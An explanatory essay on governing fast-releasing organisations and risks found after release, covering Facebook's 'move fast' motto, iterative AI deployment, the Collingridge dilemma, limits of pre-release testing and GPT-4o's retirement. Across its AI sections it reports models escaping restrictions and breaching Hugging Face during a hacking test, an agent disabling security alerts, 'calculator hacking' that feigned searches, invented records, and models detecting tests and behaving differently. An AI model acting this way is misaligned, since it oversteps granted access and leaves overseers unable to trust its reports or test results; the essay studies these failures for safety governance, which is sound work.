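# Governing fast-moving organisations when risks appear after release: innovation, limits and AI

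## What are "move fast" cultures and late-discovered risks?

An organisation with a move-fast culture values releasing systems quickly to outside users and expects to fix faults afterwards. The best-known slogan for this approach, "move fast and break things", comes from Facebook. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now defend a more careful version of the approach.

A late-discovered risk is a danger that people first recognise when a system is already in use. The classic cases are older than software. Drivers had filled Los Angeles with cars before Arie Haagen-Smit showed, in the 1950s, how their exhaust turned into smog. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found, in the 1970s, that these chemicals destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Both cases appear in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law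 review article on why societies manage some technological dangers better than others. By the time of such a discovery the technology is often embedded, in the sense that people, firms or other systems have come to depend on it. (Engineers also use "embedded system" for a chip inside a device, which is a different thing.)

An organisation that releases quickly needs a way to stop. A limit is a rule that stops or narrows development or use when a stated condition is met, and a durable limit still holds when it disadvantages those it binds. Whether a fast organisation can keep durable limits depends a good deal on the kind of mistakes it expects to make, and Facebook's founder was unusually open about the kind he expected.

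### The motto and its replacement

Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed on 1 February for its first sale of shares to the public, includes a letter to investors from the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He called the company's method "the Hacker Way". Its engineers released small versions quickly and learned from them, rather than trying to get everything right at once. The letter lists five company values, and under "Move Fast" Zuckerberg quoted the saying "Move fast and break things" and explained that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough."

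Zuckerberg wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than the opportunities they lose by being slow. It is usually easier to blame a particular person for a mistake than for a missed opportunity, so managers left to themselves become cautious. The motto was meant to counter that caution. To make moving fast practical, Facebook had also built a testing framework that could run thousands of versions of the site at once. Engineers who disagreed about an idea could build it and look at the results.

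Moving fast works so well for a website because faults are usually easy to find and undo. Suppose an engineer ships a new page layout in which one button fails. A small share of users encounter the fault, the measurements dip within hours, and the engineer restores the old layout by evening. The company has annoyed some users for a few hours and learned something about them that it would not have learned in a meeting. A firm that tries hundreds of such changes a week will learn faster than a rival that debates each one, even if most of the changes fail. This approach works as long as the fault does little harm, somebody notices it soon, and restoring the old version puts things right. Zuckerberg did not list those conditions in the letter, and working on a page layout would not force anyone to think of them.

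Other people took the letter as general advice. On the day of the filing, Eric Ries, who wrote about managing new companies, quoted an excerpt in *The Hacker Way* (Startup Lessons Learned, 2012) and called the Hacker Way "a 21st-century manifesto for a new way of doing business". He hoped readers would look past the revenue to the culture that had produced it.

At the end of 2011, Facebook had 845 million monthly users and more than seven million apps and websites connected to it. In November of that year, it had accepted a 20-year settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, which required it to change how it handled user data and privacy settings and to undergo independent privacy audits. Mistakes at Facebook could already compromise users' privacy as well as break features.

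Zuckerberg retired the motto on 30 April 2014, at the company's conference for outside developers in San Francisco, and replaced it with "move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said Facebook had been willing to tolerate a few bugs for the sake of speed, but had found over time that stopping to fix them slowed it down more than tolerating them sped it up. AP reported that the company had also lost time backing away from features that failed or that users disliked, which Zuckerberg had not mentioned.

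Facebook made firm promises along with the new slogan. It would support its core programming interfaces, which outside apps use to access its services, for at least two years after any change to them. It would also fix major bugs within 48 hours and label experimental features as experimental. These were modest limits, promised to people who had built businesses on Facebook. Zuckerberg still gave speed as the reason, and did not argue that the company had been breaking things it shouldn't have.

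Another announcement in the same speech comes closer to that. Until then, people who signed in to an app could give it data their friends had shared with them, and users had told the company that this surprised them. Zuckerberg said that from then on, everyone would have to choose for themselves whether to share their data with an app. The fix was simple, but it applied to future sign-ins and did not by itself bring back the data apps had already collected.

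### Iterative deployment

AI companies have their own doctrine of learning from use, called iterative deployment. They release AI systems in steps and strengthen safeguards as use reveals problems. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes this approach. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, it made sense to practise extreme caution early, so OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It later came to expect a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

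OpenAI says that working this way lets it learn about safety and misuse from real cases, gives society time to adapt, and lets people use the technology sooner. The approach clearly resembles the Hacker Way, but OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities before release as well as after, and it accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. For those models, it foresees narrower arrangements, such as giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

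The argument depends on how much more capable each model is than the last. If the increase is small, a failure in one model is likely to be survivable and to help developers understand the next. Both are less likely if the increase is large. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Outsiders, including its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, have also disputed the company's account of its history. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage accused it of rewriting its past approach to safety.

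### Release and internal deployment

Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether outside the organisation or only inside it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, above all for AI research, and possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They also read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release.

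Public release and internal use differ mainly in who can spot risks. When a public product goes wrong, users complain, journalists write about it, and the company often responds. Internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Drug makers, by contrast, must send the American regulator their trial plans before testing begins.

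Two OpenAI disclosures in July 2026 showed why this matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that limited internal use of an unreleased model had exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on what it had seen, added closer monitoring and then restored access for a limited group. The next day it said that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while it was measuring their hacking ability, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. In both cases models had got past restrictions that OpenAI had set, and neither case involved a publicly available version, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* noted.

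OpenAI took the first episode as support for iterative deployment. That seems fair, because few people had access, someone was watching, and the company could switch the model off. The second episode is harder to reconcile with that view, because some of the harm fell on a firm that did not use the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it in Transformer to a test flight crashing into people who were not on board. A risk can therefore be late-discovered, in the sense that it first comes to light in use, even before release.

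### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid the harm a technology does, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it had no way to foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but changing the car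 means changing much else as well.

Adoption causes both the knowledge half and the control half of the problem. People find out what a technology does by using it widely, but wide use also makes it hard to change, because other technologies adjust to it and groups form with an interest in keeping it. A company that releases sooner will learn sooner, but people may also come to depend on its technology sooner, possibly before the company has learned what it does.

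AI products can come into wide use and raise concerns very soon after release. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and within months people were using it in education, law and healthcare, and Italy had temporarily banned it over privacy concerns. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an example of the "pacing problem", in which innovation moves faster than regulators can respond.

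Collingridge thought that attempts to predict the effects of a new technology were bound to fail, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to plan for being wrong and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake "can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists some of the practical advice that follows, such as keeping several options open, choosing many small units over a few very large ones, and preferring options with low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown. Collingridge also identified signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. A web page is very flexible by these criteria, though a network that seven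 million other sites and apps connect to is less so.

The Hacker Way takes for granted something very close to Collingridge's correctable decision, but Collingridge expected people to pay for it. Monitoring and spare options cost money, and small units give up economies of scale. Croy takes this objection further, arguing that in the early days of a technology nobody can tell how much to spend on correctability. People who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have put a price on monitoring for it either. And when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible path may be reasonable. Croy's proposal, which is milder than Collingridge's, is that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct and that developers should use whatever partial predictions they can make.

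The record since 1980 also suggests that the dilemma varies in strength. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that societies have done fairly well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, because what is known about a pollutant still applies when a new machine emits it. They have also done well in civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power, where knowledge is poor but competent operators build layers of protection into a limited number of sites or standard designs. The hard cases are those where the mechanism of harm is newly found, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology itself is hard to define. The article puts AI in the last group.

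### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Two broad answers to the dilemma compete in public policy, and they differ over who must prove what. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the strict form that its critics describe, nobody may introduce an innovation until its makers have shown that it will do no harm. Many of its defenders ask only that regulators be allowed to act on incomplete evidence when the damage could be serious or irreversible. They argue that waiting for proof is itself a choice, and that a remedy may no longer be possible by the time proof arrives.

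Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, argues that experiments with new technologies should be legal by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. The idea still allows for some regulation. Most people who use the phrase want "a bit more breathing room" for innovators, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), and in an interview with the Manhattan Institute Thierer gave new drugs as an example of where a restriction may be justified. His main argument is historical. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, all of which became safer through trial and error.

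The example of the car supports both sides, since each is right about a different part of it. Trial and error worked for crashes because a crash is over in seconds and everyone can see which vehicle was in it, so engineers could learn from one crash and build a better brake. Smog was harder to trace because it came from millions of cars at once, and a chemist had to discover the connection.

### Cheap, visible, reversible

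The case for moving fast therefore depends on three assumptions about faults. The first is that a fault does little damage compared with what the organisation learns from it, and that the damage falls mostly on people who chose to use the product, but Hugging Face had not made that choice. The second is that the organisation's own measurements will detect faults soon, while few people are exposed. Chlorofluorocarbons, however, did their damage in the stratosphere, where no manufacturer was taking measurements.

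The third assumption, that faults are reversible, is the easiest to take for granted because software engineers can restore yesterday's version of a program in minutes. But restoring the program does not undo all the harm. Anyone who has copied data still has it, and a business that built its product on a feature does not get back the customers it loses when the feature is removed. Changes also tend to become harder to reverse as a system gains users. A change that takes an afternoon to undo when a system has a thousand users may be impossible to undo once a hospital runs on it.

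## Why do some risks show up only after release?

AI companies test their models before release, but they discover some dangers only once people use them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, attribute this to unexpected behaviour, attacks on the system, and uses that nobody anticipated. Even testers who think of all these possibilities will miss some failures, because a model is used far less in testing than after release.

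### Rare events and small tests

Suppose a model does harm in a fraction p of its conversations, and a tester runs n independent conversations that resemble real ones. The chance that the tester sees no harm is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when e^(−np) = 0.05, which makes np about 3. If the tester sees no harm, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

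If a test of 100,000 conversations finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 30 harms per million conversations. If the true rate is one per million, the expected number of harms in the test is 0.1, and the chance of finding none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. At a billion conversations a day, the model would still do the harm about 1,000 times a day. The tester would have needed about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

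*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day.

The rule of three also assumes that the tester will recognise the harm on sight, but testers may miss a new kind of harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched about 700,000 samples of real GPT-5.4 use for new types of misbehaviour. The researchers relied on their automated audit to catch a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. On those assumptions, they could rule out only types that occur more than about 29 times per million. The rule of three would have given about 4 per million for the same sample.

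Testers can try to extrapolate from the behaviour they observe. They can send a model the same query many times and measure how often the answer is harmful. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a few hundred attempts. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a small set of queries and used the ten highest to project the highest probability in a larger set. They extrapolated along a straight line, because the highest values lie close to one when transformed by −log(−log p) and plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

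That is impressive for such a small test, but a factor of ten is a lot of uncertainty when deciding whether to release. The forecasts also depend on which queries are in the set, and they assume that real users ask the same sort of thing as the testers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording harmful queries without changing their meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer. One query reveals little about how a model will behave, but estimates over many queries did predict the risk on new ones.

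### Unforeseen uses, slow harms and other systems

A larger test helps little if it contains the wrong prompts. One of OpenAI's standard test sets consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had perfect scores on it for extremist content. But Williams and colleagues found that in real use, the rate of such content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. Both rates are low, but the test did not reveal the increase. Presumably users were making requests unlike those that had caused the earlier failures.

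Listing possible misuses before release would help, but most organisations do not do this systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). It is also harder to do for general-purpose AI than for most products. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can say what it is for and imagine how a hospital might misuse it. A chatbot can be used for many purposes, and what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other software around it.

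Other harms build up over months and may not be visible in any one conversation. A lonely person might have a hundred pleasant chats with an AI model, none of which a tester would flag, and gradually stop calling friends. OpenAI tracks emotional reliance as a category of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 in use, but measured 32.1. Slow build-up may not explain that gap, since they trace most of their largest forecast errors to differences between their simulation and the live product. But their method would struggle to detect a slow harm, because it grades one reply at a time and the measurements covered two weeks, starting a week after release.

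Some failures occur only when two systems interact. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, meet combinations of instructions and tools that no one has tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and turned off security alerts. The instruction and the use of Slack for alerts were each reasonable, but the combination caused the failure.

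Such faults are hard to test for because an agent may call on other software hundreds of times in one task, and testers can rarely rebuild all of that software as it was. If they run an unreleased model on the live systems instead, the test itself could do the damage. Williams and colleagues had a second AI model imitate the other software's responses. They gave it the record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past responses and read-only access to the network. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the figure was only 11.6%. However, the sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, and the researchers chose ones for which they had the complete code. A developer will seldom have as good a record of its customers' systems.

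### New abilities and bad incentives

A test result can also go out of date. In May 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A month after Anthropic first launched Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tried a newer version on two simulated networks built for hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, the model completed a network that no earlier model had completed. A model with that success rate would have a 70% chance of failing a single attempt and seeming incapable.

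In that case the model had changed. People can also draw new abilities out of an unchanged model by finding a better prompt or connecting it to better tools. When testers find that a model cannot do something, their finding therefore applies only to the methods they used.

The last mechanism, reward hacking, begins in training. Developers reward a model for scoring well on some measure of good work, and the model may learn to raise the score without doing the work. GPT-5.1 developed a habit that OpenAI named "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had carried out a search. Anyone who judged the model's diligence by counting its searches would have overestimated it. When people monitor a model with the same measure that training rewards, the figures can improve as the problem gets worse.

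Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that it would have exposed the habit before release. But even knowing about the habit, they underestimated its frequency in GPT-5.4. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, the largest error in the study.

### How far better tests help

The simulation behind these forecasts is probably the best answer so far to the complaint that tests do not resemble real use. Researchers take the opening of a real conversation with the previous model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new ones. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the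 set of past failures on the same categories.

The simulation was worse at predicting the rates themselves. On the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, it did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The simulation did better where rates had changed, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

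The method needs conversations from an earlier release, which is some support for iterative deployment. But a new model that can do much more will attract different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results if a model's abilities or tools change sharply. A simulation of one million conversations also has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

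Developers can look for rare failures directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. In these audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for faults. According to Infobae, they have found models breaking rules to finish a task and inventing records without telling the user. Such an audit can show that a failure is possible, but it cannot easily show how often the failure will happen because, unlike most users, the agents are trying to cause it.

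### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in use. This assumption has become less safe because models are good at telling the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Simulations based on real conversations were much harder to recognise as tests.

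In AISI's pre-release tests, models also often raise, without being asked, the possibility that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level.

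Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. This happened even though their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

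The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked the cause with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The comparison between test and real use was only approximate, and six models is a small sample.

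Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in use, so testers cannot correct the results simply by marking them down. Running more test conversations does not help much either, because a million without a failure put an upper bound on how often the model fails in tests, and its failure rate in use may differ. Bodies that run the tests have begun to qualify their favourable results for this reason. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but did not conclude that they never would, partly because the models might have recognised the test. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic, which makes both models, concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

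### What developers watch after release

If tests before release cannot reveal every risk, developers have to keep monitoring a model once people are using it. Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers for commitments to do this. A company may do more than its framework describes, so the counts below cover only public commitments.

| Practice after release | Clear | Vague | Absent |
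|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for users and others to report problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Payments to outsiders who find faults | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs after they leave the system | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Most daily monitoring is automatic. Filters check user inputs and model outputs, slower programs recheck anything suspicious, and others periodically scan stored logs. This suits misuse that a developer already knows how to recognise. People are still needed for much of the rest. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the others.

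Developers see least of what happens outside their own service. Suppose a bank builds a loan adviser on another company's model, and the adviser gives slightly worse advice to one group of customers. The developer sees millions of ordinary requests from the bank, the bank sees individual answers that all look reasonable, and a customer sees one refusal. Each has part of the evidence, but perhaps nobody has a reason to combine it. When effects are this diffuse, detection may depend entirely on the people affected, who first have to realise that something went wrong. Fuller records would help, but would also mean storing more of what users say in private.

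AI also lacks a widely used system for reporting near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Older high-risk industries routinely collect these reports because near misses are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Without such a system, a company may learn from its own near misses while its competitors do not.

### Unknown risks and unshared ones

Nobody could have known about some risks before release. For example, nobody could have measured how a year of daily conversation with a chatbot affects people until people had spent a year doing it. For such risks, a company can only follow Collingridge's advice and keep its decisions easy to correct.

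In other cases somebody knew about the risk, or at least suspected it, and it made no difference. Before OpenAI released the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, some of its testers said the model seemed slightly off. People still argue about how early the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx understood the drug's danger to the heart. In such cases the information already existed, so better tests would not have solved the problem. Someone with the power to act on the information had to receive it and take it seriously.

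This makes it worrying that only four of the 11 frameworks clearly describe a way for staff to raise concerns. Anthropic's is one of the more developed, with three channels for employees, including an anonymous one for reporting possible breaches of its safety commitments. The path is less certain for people outside the company. An engineer at a cloud provider who notices something odd in a customer's traffic, for example, may not know which developer to tell, or whether the contract allows it.

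It is easy to judge this unfairly in hindsight. Calculator hacking seems to be an intermediate case, since nobody had hidden it and an audit OpenAI developed later would have found it. A warning that looks unmistakable after an accident may have arrived among thousands of others, most of them false. Staff have to check alerts by hand, and if a company makes its monitors more sensitive so that they miss less, its staff will also have more false alarms to check.

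## Why is a risk found late hard to fix?

Finding a danger solves only the knowledge half of the Collingridge dilemma. Someone still has to change a system that people have built their work or habits around, and many of them would rather keep it as it is. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users objected strongly.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, OpenAI trained updates to the model on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers. People inside the company credited the model with large jumps in daily users. It also flattered people, and when an update in April 2025 made the flattery absurd, OpenAI went back to the March version, which was still sycophantic.

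On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from users who had lost a way of working or felt they had lost a companion. One wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post drew 10,000 upvotes. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back and called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on for work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that GPT-4o soon returned for all paying users and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

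In October, Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing some users harm they did not want. He still told paying adults that they could keep it for now. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions in protest, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though at ChatGPT's size that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Since August only subscribers had been able to use it, and they had to pick it from a menu for every new chat. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, these restrictions meant fewer people depended on the model when it was finally withdrawn. But the gradual withdrawal also kept the model available for six more months, even though Altman himself had said it was harming some people.

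Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts that carried the protest's hashtag during nine days in August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model tended to use the language of rights, and concluded that the forced change had helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are not typical users, so the percentages cannot show how common attachment was among users generally. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts. In roughly 15% of them, people described their own experiences with GPT-4o, and others discussed notice periods and whether the replacement was ready.

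Users' attachment to a model is a form of dependence that is hard to address because it may be part of the fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, some of the strongest opposition to a fix will come from the users most affected by the problem.

It is also difficult to know how much people depend on a system until someone takes it away. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) points out that most studies look at language models while they are available. In its own study, knowledge workers went without them for four days. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provided a larger test. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' work, and that less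 experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. This suggests companies and users may overestimate how much they would lose by stopping. But the ban came only months after ChatGPT's launch, and people have had years since to build it into their work.

### Business customers and past investment

A firm that builds a product on a model tailors its instructions to that model and checks the results. A newer model may be better overall but still give answers the firm's software cannot handle. OpenAI therefore advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers before switching. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster.

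Businesses, universities and developers kept GPT-4o for longer than ordinary users did. Businesses and universities could use it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can build on it until 14 January 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT, and some may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The difference may be justified, since people are unlikely to confide in a model that sorts invoices, but developers can also build AI companions.

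Notice only helps customers who act on it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source software projects moved off retired models, and classes 89% of the moves involving Anthropic's models as "reactive". The figures were 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, too close to tell apart given the uncertainty. If so many projects react late to a planned retirement, an emergency withdrawal would presumably catch almost all of them unprepared.

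*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting AI models after release, describes the risks to a developer of withdrawing a model in an emergency. Customers' products may break, and the customers may move to a less careful competitor. They may also have a legal claim if their contracts do not allow the developer to withdraw the model. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths.

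Past investment adds to the reluctance to stop. Managers have to justify the money they asked for, even though stopping will not bring it back and it should not affect the decision. Customers also invest time and effort in a product. Some users in Lai's study had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around them, and complained that its removal had made that effort worthless.

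### Liability and disputed causes

Shortly before GPT-4o's final retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, said OpenAI had known about the danger and should have acted sooner.

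A company facing such claims has an obvious reason to describe a withdrawal as routine. OpenAI's announcement attributed the withdrawal to low usage and improvements in newer models, and did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model was being withdrawn because the company found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lawsuits affected the wording.

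Silence of this kind makes it harder for other developers to learn from a failure. *AI Debris* (2026) describes how documenting its own failure candidly puts an organisation at a disadvantage to less candid competitors. Some safety-critical industries deal with this by separating the reporting of a failure from punishment for it. Liability can also speed up a fix, because a company that keeps selling a product despite a known danger invites further claims. The lawyers suing OpenAI say their lawsuits helped push it to act.

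The cause of the harm was also open to argument. The Human Line Project, a victims' support group, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, and most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had been the default model of the most popular chatbot, so it might have appeared in most cases even if it was no worse than the others. A fair comparison would need each model's rate of harm per user, and would have to allow for the possibility that people already in distress were drawn to GPT-4o. Some users credited GPT-4o with saving their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

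Honest doubt is normal when people have only just identified a way a technology does harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this doubt gets mixed up with the doubts of those who would lose money from a fix. The article also recounts Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters' argument that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates and the fleet catches too many. An AI company is under similar pressure when it estimates the harm done by its own best-selling model.

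### Normalisation of deviance

People can also become used to a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings in one of the booster rockets had become too stiff in the cold to hold back hot gas. Shuttles had returned safely from earlier flights with eroded O-rings, so NASA concluded that it had a margin of safety, even though the design did not allow for any erosion.

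The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision. Each anomaly the shuttle survived became the new standard of acceptable risk, so a slightly worse one did not seem alarming. Vaughan thought NASA's staff had mostly followed its rules and so did not notice how far their standard had moved. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, put more weight on the launch schedule, which NASA wanted to keep up to justify its investment in the shuttle. The two explanations are compatible, because a busy schedule gives people a reason to accept the next anomaly.

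*Reflections on safety*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from the Challenger disaster, recalls Feynman's finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the engineers were right, the chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. So the 24 safe flights were very weak evidence for the managers' figure. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

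An AI company can drift in the same way if it releases several models with a known fault and nothing terrible happens. The rollback of April 2025 may be a slight example, since the March version of GPT-4o also flattered people but looked normal compared with the update.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer, so once the weights are published or stolen, the developer cannot switch off the copies or even count them. A developer that published the weights can take down the download page or release a safer version, but people can keep using the copies they already have. They can also train those copies further, including to remove the safeguards.

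On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had called that equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warned that if Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

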